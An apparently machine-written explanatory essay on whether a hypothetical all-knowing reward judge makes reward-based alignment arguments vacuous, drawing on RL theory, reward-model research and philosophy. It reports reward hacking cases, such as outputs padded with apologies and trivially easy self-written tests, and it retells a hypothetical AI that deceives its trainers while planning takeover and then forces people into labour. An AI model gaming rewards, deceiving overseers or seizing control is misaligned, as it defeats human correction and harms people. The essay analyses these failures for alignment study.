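# Whether a reward oracle that knows the true value of every output makes the reward signal vacuous

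## How reward signals train a model, and where the all-knowing judge comes in

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an AI model on scores. The model produces an output (an answer, a program, a plan), a judge scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores make up the reward signal. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants use these methods after first training the model to predict text. Their judge can be a person, a program that runs tests, or a second model that predicts what people would prefer.

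All of these judges make mistakes, so researchers discussing how to train AI systems safely often assume a judge that makes none and returns the true value of any output. Nobody knows how to build such a judge, and assuming one may leave the argument with nothing to prove. Whether it does depends partly on how scores change a model during training.

### Training on scores

Researchers call the model in training a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Given the request and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn.

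Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, set out the basic method in three steps. The trainer samples a number of outputs from the policy, evaluates each one, and then updates the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the expected score. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$, and $R(y)$ for the score. The aim is to make

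$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

as large as possible. With $m$ sampled outputs, the direction in which to move the parameters is roughly

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(R(y_i) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes output $y_i$ more probable, and the bracket in front of it sets the sign and size of that change. The baseline $b$ is typically an estimate of the average score, so an output becomes more likely if it scores above the average and less likely if it scores below. Suppose the policy writes four answers and the judge gives them 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the three good answers each get a weight of +0.25 and the bad one gets −0.75. If all four had scored 1, every weight would be zero and the policy would not change, however accurate the judge was.

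In language-model training, the judge usually scores each output once, after it is complete. A score of 0 for a program doesn't show which line is faulty. The training procedure has to infer that statistically from the scores of many programs.

The formula uses only the judge's score. Xiao and Zhu note that $R$ need not be differentiable (a smooth function with a computable slope), so any reward function will work, such as a star rating or a pass or fail from a test suite. A theorist can therefore put an imaginary judge into the same equation without changing the rest of it.

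### Why a learned model does the judging

Training samples a great many outputs and needs a score for each. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that reinforcement learning with deep networks can take weeks of real time to master one Atari video game, and that a person cannot practically give feedback on every interaction. A reward model addresses this by learning to predict the score a slower judge would give.

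*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method for training chatbots. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample outputs from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use the ratings to optimise the language model.

The preferences are often simple comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives answer $a$ a number $r(a)$ and answer $b$ a number $r(b)$, and its training adjusts those numbers until

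$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

fits the choices people made. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of three points about 95%. Only the gap matters; add ten points to every answer and the predictions are the same. Once the reward model has learned from comparisons, the trainer uses it to score answers singly, including any number of answers that no person has read.

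From then on the policy receives a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the output's true value and may differ from it. Lambert calls the reward signal in this setting "at best a proxy objective". Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, partly to keep training stable and partly because they do not trust the proxy on text very different from its training data.

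The distrust is justified because optimisation favours any output that the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores wrongly. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while true value stays the same or falls. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme example. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the over-trained policy named none and instead repeated, at length, that companies should ensure integrity, transparency, compliance and trust. The proxy reward model scored this 7.1, while a separate "gold" model standing in for the truth scored it −0.9. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Padding, flattering agreement and made-up reasoning are more common forms, according to the survey *Reward Hacking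 in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The damage is easy to miss early on because true quality tends to rise along with the proxy for a while before it starts to fall, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues describe in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

### The oracle

In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical box that a program can call to solve any instance of some problem in a single step, by unspecified means. The problem can even be one that no program can solve, such as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing introduced the idea in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes his only comment on the oracle's nature, which was that "it cannot be a machine". His earlier work had been about effective methods, which a simple mechanism can carry out. The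 entry explains that "effective" here "means doing, not merely imagining or postulating", whereas an oracle is only postulated.

Computer scientists prove results about oracles, hypothetical devices that solve a given problem, even when nobody can build them. If an oracle for problem A would make problem B easy, then A and B are related whether or not the oracle exists. Some results establish limits. For example, a machine with a halting oracle can decide whether ordinary programs halt, but it cannot decide, in general, whether machines with the same oracle halt. So an impossible assumption can have consequences that are neither obvious nor trivial, at least when the problem the oracle solves has an exact definition.

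A *true-value oracle* applies this idea to training. It is an imagined judge that returns the correct value of any output, with no explanation of how it does so. Two examples show how much more it can do than an ordinary judge.

Take a program that sorts lists of eight whole numbers, each between 0 and 255. There are $2^{64}$ such lists, about 18 quintillion. The policy has written a program that sorts all of them correctly except one. An ordinary judge runs tests, and a million random lists would include the bad one with a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion, so the program passes. Trying every list, at a billion a second, would keep one machine busy for some 585 years. A large cluster could get that down to months, and would then have to start again on the next program the policy wrote. The oracle marks the program down at once. (A single failure in $2^{64}$ may sound harmless. It isn't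 if somebody knows which list it is and can feed it in on purpose.)

The other example is a policy memo, in the everyday sense of "policy", that advises a finance ministry on changing the state pension. Whether the advice is good depends on how people save, work and retire over the next forty years. A judge reading the memo today can check the arithmetic, the sources and the clarity of the writing, and a reward model trained on such judges will predict their reactions to those things. The oracle returns the value of the advice itself today, without waiting to see how it turns out.

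Checking the program takes labour, but everything that determines whether it is correct is already in its code. The memo is harder to judge for a different reason, which is that much of what determines whether it is good has not happened yet. Leike and colleagues list both difficulties among the reasons people struggle to evaluate outcomes directly. A domain can be extremely technical (their example is x86 machine code) or have delayed effects (a new gene introduced into an existing ecosystem). They conclude that unaided humans cannot solve such tasks by reward modelling.

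### Why anyone assumes such a judge

Xiao and Zhu propose the oracle as a remedy for training a policy too hard against an imperfect reward model, a problem they equate with reward hacking in a footnote. They write that the ideal approach might be an "oracle reward model" that perfectly captures the task's true objectives and that the policy cannot trick. They quickly set the idea aside because the world is too complex and it is too hard to define everything that contributes to a good outcome. Instead, they recommend combining several reward models, for instance in a weighted sum, so that the errors of any single one matter less. The oracle in this passage is an ideal that better reward models would approach, and Xiao and Zhu offer no way to build it.

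Leike and colleagues prove a related result. Let $H$ be the set of histories, meaning full records of what a system did and observed, that correspond to aligned behaviour. If $H$ is not empty, there exists a reward function whose optimal policies produce behaviour from $H$ with probability 1. This function rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. They call this example trivial, and it is, because all the difficulty lies in specifying what belongs to $H$. The proof still rules out the worry that no reward function could specify the right behaviour, even in principle. They acknowledge that it leaves open whether a reward model could represent that function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases, and whether training against it would produce the behaviour.

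Correct scoring would not end every kind of reward hacking either. Leike and colleagues distinguish *gaming*, where the policy exploits a mistake in the reward function, from *tampering*, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward, such as the reward model's code or the machine register that holds the score. An oracle that never errs removes the mistakes but doesn't stop the policy from altering the code or the register. To rule out all reward hacking, we must also assume that the oracle's scores reach the training process intact.

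Safety arguments more often use the judge as a simplifying assumption. Supposing that the feedback was always right rules out scoring errors as the cause of anything that goes wrong after training. For example, if reviewers who accept or reject a policy's code changes never err during training, and the policy still does harm once it is in use, the explanation must involve something besides the scores it received. Perhaps its habits carried over badly to situations that training never covered. Leike and colleagues explicitly make a milder assumption, that a model can learn users' intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy", and their research programme depends on it.

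Experimenters have a more practical reason to want the all-knowing judge. They need known true values to measure how far a proxy has strayed, so they stipulate those values. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model instead of people to supply the labels. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) counts proxy reward that a gold reward does not back, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a setting with only five outputs, each with a stipulated true reward. Such judges exist, but they are all-knowing only inside the experiment, and none of them could determine whether the pension memo was good advice.

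Calling the oracle vacuous could therefore mean that it is right only by definition, that its scores would teach a policy nothing, or that nobody could ever compute them. Two questions help to separate these meanings. The first is whether the oracle's scores would inform the learner if the oracle existed and a developer connected it to the training procedure. They might not. If every sorting program the policy writes fails on one list, and the oracle gives them all the same low score, then every score equals the average and the policy does not change. The second question arises because the oracle does not exist. Suppose we replace it with a *feasible judge*, which is limited to checks that could be carried out with stated time, information and help. For the program, that might mean a week on a test cluster, and for the memo, today's evidence and a good research assistant. Would the assumption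 still be useful to a designer, or would the judge lack the knowledge that made the oracle worth assuming?

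## What the "true value" of an output could mean

We can't answer either question until we know what the oracle's number measures. "True value" has at least four plausible meanings, and an output's score often depends on which one we use.

### Four meanings

Suppose the pension memo recommends a reform. On today's evidence, the reform has an 80% chance of leaving people 10 units better off and a 20% chance of leaving them 20 units worse off (the unit doesn't matter here). The ministry adopts it, a financial crisis arrives in year twelve, and the bad outcome happens. Write $U$ for the worth of a course of events. An oracle could then return any of these:

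- *Actual value*, $U(h_y)$, is the worth of the events $h_y$ that in fact follow output $y$. The memo gets −20.
- *Expected value*, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid y, I]$, is the average worth of what might follow, weighting each possibility by its probability given a stated body of information $I$. The memo gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4.
- *Output quality*, $q(y)$, is how well the output meets a standard for things of its kind, regardless of what happens afterwards or how the policy arrived at it. The memo does well if its arithmetic is right and its recommendation follows from its evidence.
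- *Quality with reasons*, $q(y, z)$, also takes account of $z$, the reasons for which the policy chose the output. If the policy recommended the reform because the minister already liked it, the memo does badly, even if every sentence in it is correct.

The last two can differ when a solution reaches the right answer by luck. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that finds $x = -5$ instead of 5 but still gives the right final answer, because the question asks for $|x|$.

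The first two meanings can differ because of bad luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences), Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Buying the ticket was wrong judged by its actual consequences, but a good thing to do judged by what Alice could reasonably expect.

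| Output | Actual value | Expected value | Output quality | Quality with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from wrong working | High | Depends on the information | High | Low |
| Bus ticket home, then a freak accident | Low | High | High | High |
| Pension memo written to please, then a crisis | Low | High on today's evidence | High | Low |

### Whose information?

Expected value is a set of scores, one for each body of information. Suppose a better forecaster has data that put the chance of the bad pension outcome at 40%. The memo's expected value then drops from +4 to −2, though its text is unchanged. The encyclopedia entry makes the same point with an example about rotten hamburger meat. Bob serves the meat to his children without noticing the rot, which he could easily have seen. His son Don serves it to his sister without knowing that rotten meat makes people ill. Neither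 did wrong if only foreseen consequences count, Bob did if foreseeable ones count, and both did if likely ones count.

If an oracle has all the information there is, the expected value of an output equals its actual value in a world without chance. But according to PhilPapers' summary of *objective and subjective consequentialism*, if the world is not deterministic, there may be no fact about what an act's outcome would be, only a spread of probabilities. In that case, an oracle that scores the memo today could report nothing more definite than those probabilities.

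The choice between actual and expected value matters less in training than in judging a single case, provided there are many cases. If luck affects similar outputs independently, actual value equals expected value (at the true odds) plus noise that averages to zero, and training over many outputs averages that noise out. A policy that advised a million travellers would learn much the same thing from either score, though more slowly from actual value. Advice on a pension reform, which produces one result in forty years, gives training too few results to average out the luck.

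Human judges also find it hard to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to people and told them the outcomes. The subjects knew they had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking more highly when the outcome was good. The first experiment had only 20 subjects, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reproduced the effect with 692.

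A worse problem arises if the judge's information comes from the policy. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings a language model gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings it gave after a simulation of what happened next. They tested both chatbots with 200 people. The ratings at the end of the conversation were almost equal, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the rating for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The researchers also computed true utility, scoring −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. It averaged −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second.

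An immediate rating is a kind of expected value, but the chatbot can raise it by giving the customer false information. The simulated outcomes were also forecasts, but nothing the chatbot told the customer could change them. So a definition of expected value needs to specify where the information comes from as well as how much of it there is.

### Do reasons add anything to a right answer?

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, calls the reward a designer intends "already a choice". For example, rewarding a right answer reached through flawed steps is a scoring error only if the designer wanted to reward valid reasoning.

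The reasons a policy produced an output are useful to a trainer as evidence about future outputs. Training makes whatever produced the output more likely to operate again, and a method that worked by luck will probably fail next time. If we want only the one output, though, the reasons seem not to matter. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, observes that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. By the same argument, a correct sorting program is no worse if the policy found it by luck.

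*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that it matters in practice whether an output's value depends on its derivation as well as its answer. Annotators found a correct result with a flawed derivation in 16.98% of the model responses they checked, on college-level science and mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues then trained a model with a judge that rewarded a response only when both the answer and the derivation were sound. It scored 8.29, 9.12 and 7.31 percentage points higher on three mathematics benchmarks than a model rewarded for answers alone.

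This falls slightly short of quality with reasons as defined above. The judge read the model's written derivation, which is part of the output. It shows the reasons for the answer only if the model actually used it to reach the answer.

### Reward now and value later

Reinforcement learning also distinguishes reward from value, and this distinction is independent of the four meanings. *Reward* is what a situation is worth in itself, at the moment it occurs. *Long-run value* also counts everything that can be expected to follow from it. Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning* that a designer can write down the reward for chess exactly: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Keeping the queen earns no reward, but it has long-run value because it helps to win.

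Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly things can go when a designer mixes the two up. They define long-run value as

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(S_t) - r_*\big) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right],$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $r_*$ is the best average reward that any policy can achieve, and the expectation assumes that an optimal policy acts from state $s$ onwards. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals $(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$ for some $\beta$ above zero.

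The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward, say 100. Each attempt to move from the common state to the stepping stone succeeds, say, 1 time in 100. From the stepping stone, the policy can stay put or move to the goal, and from the goal it drops back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on and averages a reward of about 0.97 per step. The stepping stone's immediate reward is lower than the common state's, but its long-run value is about 97 points higher because the goal is one move away.

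Now suppose the designer sees that the stepping stone is a good place to be and gives it a proxy reward of 5. A policy that stays there collects 5 at every step, while one that keeps going round the circuit averages about 1.03. Training therefore produces a policy that reaches the stepping stone and never leaves, for a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this result if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to get back to.

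People can cause the same mistake unintentionally, because they choose between options partly by what they expect to come next. A second theorem covers the case where people compare single steps by long-run value but the learning method assumes they are comparing reward. With unlimited data, the method then learns long-run value and labels it reward. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. A policy trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

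The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble elsewhere when high-reward states are hard to revisit and some low-reward states are easy to revisit and have high long-run value. The confusion is also avoidable in principle. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models people as judging a stretch of behaviour by its rewards plus the value they expect from its final state. Under that model, a learner can still recover what people want, whatever those people believe about the future.

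What the oracle should return depends on how the trainer uses its scores. If the oracle scores a finished memo once, it makes sense to return long-run value, since no later score will reflect the memo's consequences. If it scores every step and the trainer adds up the scores, it should return reward. If the trainer summed long-run values instead, the policy would still get stuck on the stepping stone, even if the oracle reported the value of every state with perfect accuracy.

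A trainer can also use long-run value safely by relying on an overseer's forecast of it instead of adding up later rewards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each action only on its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The forecast must not depend on what actually happens next. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so easy that almost any code passed. With the forecast-based method, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

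The drawback is that the policy won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. A judge scoring the move by its expected value, given the information those players had, would have marked it down.

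### Two stories about pull requests

Alignment researchers often divide the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* roughly defines outer alignment as specifying a reward function that captures human preferences, and inner alignment as ensuring that a policy trained on that function tries to act in accordance with those preferences. The division becomes less clear when we try to define correct reward.

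Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, demonstrated the difficulty in January 2023 with two versions of one story. In the short version, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The system gets a reward whenever human programmers accept a pull request as useful, and their judgments are correct throughout training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day accepting pull requests that add useless print statements.

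The long version adds that the system noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the humans while already planning to take over.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both versions. A majority called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all called the long version inner misalignment. Those answers are inconsistent, because the long version is the short one with more information. If the long version is clearly inner misalignment, the short version can at most be ambiguous.

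One way to classify the stories is to ask whether the feedback during training was bad (outer misalignment) or the policy generalised badly from good feedback (inner misalignment). The answer depends on what "good feedback" means. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, the humans gave good feedback in both versions, so both are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding only good outputs chosen for the right reasons, the long version is outer misalignment, because the humans rewarded useful code that the system wrote in order to deceive them. The short version is then ambiguous because it doesn't give the system's reasons.

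Shah concludes that sorting failures into these two categories is a mistake and that a plan is more useful. In this plan, developers choose a definition of good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations in which the system would act badly and correct its behavior there. The definition can vary with the setting. For formal tasks, Shah suggests one based on what a time-limited checker could confirm. How much the feedback process has to do also depends on the definition. If the definition covers the system's reasons for an output, someone has to look inside the system to find out whether it is being deceptive, a task researchers would usually have classified as inner alignment.

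I think the oracle's definition also determines how much it has to see. An oracle that judges only output quality needs to see only the code. It would have correctly accepted every pull request in both versions, and the farms would still have followed. An oracle that also judges the system's reasons would have rejected the deceptive pull requests, but it needs access to the system's reasoning. Assuming it has that access is a much stronger assumption than assuming it knows whether some code works.

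Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leans towards counting a system's reasons as part of an output's value. Its goal is feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the system's reasons for the output and could reflect without limit. It also treats harm the system had no way to know about as a mistake rather than misalignment. For example, a joke about death is harmful if the user is at a funeral, but the system's reasons for making it may have been fine if nobody told it about the funeral.

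### When the reward has no settled extension

Ngo's simplest way to tell outer from inner misalignment is to put a trained policy in a new environment and see how the original reward function scores it there. If the policy is competent but does something undesirable, the failure is outer misalignment if it gets high reward and inner misalignment if it gets low reward. This works when the environments are similar, as when a Go program moves from playing machines to playing people. Ngo warns that when the environments differ greatly, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward function, even for human evaluators.

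In the pull request example, "this change improves the code" and "a reviewer accepted this change" gave the same score every time during training because the reviewers were always right. The training record is therefore consistent with either one being the reward function, even though they give opposite scores on the farms.

Ngo offers some ways round this. One is to ask whether the misbehaviour was caused mainly by the rewards the policy received in training or by its inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to generalise in some ways rather than others). We could measure that by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. Another is to look at the goals a policy represents internally, and call bad goals an outer failure to the extent that different rewards could have prevented them. A more speculative version, for policies that keep learning in use, is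 to ask whether better feedback at that stage could have changed their goals in time.

These alternatives need only the rewards that were given, or could have been, so nobody has to score the new environment with the old function. A true-value oracle does have to score the new environment, because by definition it has a score for any output in any situation. This isn't very difficult for the farms, since almost everyone would agree that forced labour is bad, whatever the acceptance button records. The pension memo is harder. Suppose that in thirty years machines do most paid work and few people have jobs to retire from. The reform could be judged by whether it replaced a fixed share of earlier wages, kept old people out of poverty, or treated generations equally. Today a ministry might use these standards almost interchangeably, but in that future they could rank the same reform quite differently.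 Someone who thinks there is a fact about which standard is right can say that the oracle uses that one, but anyone else has to choose a standard before the oracle can return a score.

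## The argument that an all-knowing judge assumes the problem away

Even if we settle on one standard for the pension reform, so that there is a fact about how good the memo is, there is a more basic objection to the oracle. Aligning an AI system is hard largely because nobody can reliably say which of its outputs are good, so assuming a judge who can seems to assume the problem away. Calling this assumption vacuous can mean three different things.

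### Three kinds of vacuity

- *Definitional vacuity*: a claim is true only because we defined the judge as right, so it tells us nothing new. An example is "the program the oracle scores highest is the best program".
- *Informational vacuity*: the score does not distinguish the outputs the policy produces, so the learner gains nothing from it. This happens when every sorting program in a batch has the same flaw and gets the same low score.
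- *Practical vacuity*: no procedure exists that would compute the score, so the assumption cannot guide a design. The true value of the pension memo is the obvious case.

A judge can have any of these faults without the others. A test suite that every program passes is informationally vacuous, even though it runs in seconds and its verdicts aren't correct by definition. An oracle for the halting problem is practically vacuous, but the theorems about it took work to prove. The true-value oracle would often be very informative if we had it, because it would pick out the one bad program among four.

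The faults also differ in how long they last. A judge may stop being informative during training, once the policy writes only correct programs. Practical vacuity comes in degrees. For instance, whether a procedure for checking all $2^{64}$ lists "exists" depends on how many machines the developer can afford.

### The argument, step by step

The complaint runs as follows.

1. By definition, the judge returns the true value of any output.
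2. So "the highest-scoring output is the best output" is true by definition.
3. A statement that is true by definition gives no method for producing the score.
4. So a safety argument that rests on the judge leaves the hard part undone.

The argument infers practical vacuity from definitional vacuity. Its opening line is a stipulation, so it can't be false, but we don't have to introduce a judge that way. We could first describe a judge, such as a professional tester with a week on a computing cluster, and then claim that the tester's scores are correct. That claim isn't true by definition, and it is false for our sorting program.

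The stipulation implies that the highest-scoring output is the best one, but it doesn't guarantee that training on the oracle's scores will produce that output. The policy may never find it, or may learn something unintended from the scores it gets.

The step from definition to method is too general, because many definitions do provide a way to check whether something meets them. A sorting program, for example, is correct if, for every list, it returns the same numbers in ascending order. A programmer could check this by running the program on every list. That method is slow, but the programmer can start from the same definition and look for a faster one, such as a mathematical proof that the program works. The oracle's definition offers no such starting point, because "the true value of the memo" contains nothing to check.

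The objection that an all-knowing judge assumes the problem away succeeds against an argument that a system will be safe because such a judge will score it, since that argument depends on scores that it gives no way to obtain. An argument that a system could be unsafe even if an all-knowing judge scored it doesn't require anyone to produce a score, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

### A penalty that aligns almost any reward

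Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, express this complaint algebraically. They define an *alignment verifier*, a function $R_a$ that returns 1 if a sequence of world states is aligned with human interests and 0 if it is not. This is a true-value oracle with a one-bit output. A reward $R$ counts as aligned if every policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum achievable has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of producing a sequence for which $R_a$ returns 1.

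They remark that, trivially, almost every reward becomes aligned if we replace it with

$$R + c\,(R_a - 1)$$

for a very large number $c$. When $R_a$ accepts a sequence, the bracket is zero and the reward stays as it was. When $R_a$ rejects it, the reward falls by $c$.

One of their examples is a fleet of self-driving cars whose designer rewards them for avoiding accidents, keeping to the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off down the highway, empty, at exactly the legal speed. The reward is excellent, but any human observer would see that something had gone wrong. With some invented numbers, the penalty works like this:

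| What the fleet does | $R$ | Chance that $R_a = 0$ | Expected reward, $c = 1{,}000$ | Expected reward, $c = 101{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries passengers | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Locks them out and drives around empty | 100 | 1 | −900 | −100,900 |
| Carries passengers faster, but 1 run in 200 ends in a lock-out | 96 | 0.005 | 91 | −409 |

Without the penalty, the empty cars score highest. With $c = 1{,}000$, they lose by a wide margin, but the faster service with occasional lock-outs scores one point higher than the ordinary one. The larger penalty removes that advantage too.

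To find a large enough $c$, suppose $R$ always lies between 0 and 100, and at least one policy never produces a sequence that $R_a$ rejects. That policy gets at least 0, while a policy with a probability $p$ of rejection gets at most $100 - cp$. If training comes within 1 point of the best achievable reward, the policy it finds must get at least −1, so $p$ is at most $101/c$. Setting $c = 101{,}000$ therefore keeps the risk to at most one in a thousand. But if every available policy carries a 5% risk, no penalty will bring the risk down to that level.

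The bound depends only on the range of $R$. If we replaced the designer's balance of safety, speed and comfort with a reward from 0 to 100 for how shiny the cars are, the same $c$ would give the same guarantee. The fleet might be useless, but it would be aligned in the sense defined above, because all the protection comes from $R_a$. The existence proof by Leike and colleagues has the same structure, with their set of aligned histories in place of the verifier.

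Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that although people usually have some intuitive sense of what $R_a$ should accept, "it is hard to efficiently express it as a computer function". The difficulty depends on the task. For the sorting program, $R_a$ takes only a few lines of code but a very long time to run. For the pension memo, $R_a$ would need a rule for which futures are acceptable and forty years of complete states of the world as input, and nobody has either.

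Even a correct verifier can be uninformative, depending on what it takes into account. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to a verifier that counts every later consequence. If self-driving cars work perfectly and professional drivers then lose their jobs and riot, such a verifier returns 0, and the cars count as misaligned. They say that a theory that sets no limit on which consequences count is vacuous. In the algebra above, if unrest follows no matter how the cars drive, every policy loses the same $c$ and training proceeds as if the verifier weren't there.

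Their remedy is to judge a policy only by the states of a limited environment, such as a simulator. But a verifier can also have too little information. They prove that learning from a fixed dataset is safe by their definition, because the model's answers don't change which examples come up. In the proof, the verifier is given the examples but not the answers, so it returns the same verdict on every model trained on that data. The theorem captures a real difference, since a learner of this kind can't rearrange the world during training to raise its score, but it provides no evidence that a particular model's answers are harmless.

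### Writing the verifier down

To write $R_a$, a careful programmer would first have to decide what the function takes as its input. Both obvious choices cause trouble, even for a goal as simple as making as many paperclips as possible.

One choice is to compute the score from what the system observes. The programmer then needs to know in advance what a world full of paperclips looks like through the system's sensors. Worse, the score counts only the paperclips in view, so a system that turns away from a pile of them to make more loses reward. If somebody later adds a camera or takes one offline for repair, the scoring function receives inputs it wasn't written for.

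The other choice is to compute the score from the system's internal model of the world, which can include paperclips that are out of sight. But a system that keeps learning will revise that model. A function that reads "number of paperclips" from a particular place in the network becomes meaningless once the network stores the information differently or stops dividing the world into objects like paperclips. To prevent this, the programmer would have to understand the internal representations of a system that doesn't exist yet.

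These difficulties don't prove that the task is impossible. They don't arise in chess, where the rules fix every possible position, or in the sorting task. They are far worse for the pension memo than for the paperclips, because "pensioners are better off" is harder to define than "there is another paperclip", and people disagree about it.

Scoring only the outputs that a policy will produce, rather than every possible state of the world, would help if those outputs stayed familiar, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including strange outputs that the programmer never thought about. The usual alternative to writing the scoring function by hand is to learn it from examples that people have labelled. A learned function is a reward model, however, so its scores are again a proxy for true value. Somebody still has to decide whether an output is good when the examples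 don't settle it.

### "Whatever it takes"

Philosophers have encountered the same kind of empty idealisation in debates about colour and value. The issue goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts but disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love an act because it is pious, whereas Euthyphro thinks their love makes it pious.

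Crispin Wright's 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* discusses a modern version, in which something is red if and only if normal observers would see it as red in normal circumstances. Wright points out that "normal" has two readings. In the statistical reading, normal observers function as most of us do most of the time, and normal circumstances include the usual light. In the other, "normal" means that nothing in the observer or the surroundings interferes with the capacity to detect red. Wright credits Mark Johnston with suggesting, in classes at Princeton in 1986, that such statements can be read in two ways, but the explanation in terms of "normal" is Wright's own.

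On the statistical reading, the sentence is a real claim about red things and people. On the other reading it could hardly be false, because an observer who gets the colour wrong must have had some impediment. Wright's later work turned this into an explicit test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he requires the conditions to be substantial, which rules out any "whatever-it-takes" formulation that guarantees a correct judgment by fiat, so he avoids "ideal conditions". His list for colour includes an attentive observer with normal eyesight and the light of a cloudy summer's day at noon. He also requires that the conditions presuppose nothing about the answer, and nothing on his list mentions the object's colour.

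The true-value oracle fails this test. "An output is good if and only if an ideal judge would say so" is trivial if "ideal" means whatever it takes to be right. If we replace the ideal judge with a tester who has a week on a cluster, the sentence has content but is false, because the tester would approve the program that fails on one list. Any judge we describe without mentioning the right answer can be wrong.

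Some descriptions of a judge seem informative but only restate that its scores are correct. The lecture notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004) discuss a parallel case. Wright considers the claim that a person intends to do something if and only if she believes she does, provided that she is attentive, understands what an intention is and is not self-deceived. The last condition is illegitimate as it stands, because it amounts to requiring that she not be wrong about her intention. The description "a judge whom the policy cannot fool" has the same defect if being fooled just means giving the wrong score.

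There are two ways to repair it. Wright drops the proviso and claims only that we are justified in accepting what a person believes about her own intentions unless we have evidence against it. A developer could similarly treat a reviewer's verdict as correct until something shows that the policy misled the reviewer. The other repair is to replace the proviso with a condition we can check without knowing the right verdict. In the shopping-chatbot experiment by Liang and colleagues, for example, the ratings given after simulated outcomes were based on information that the chatbot's claims couldn't alter.

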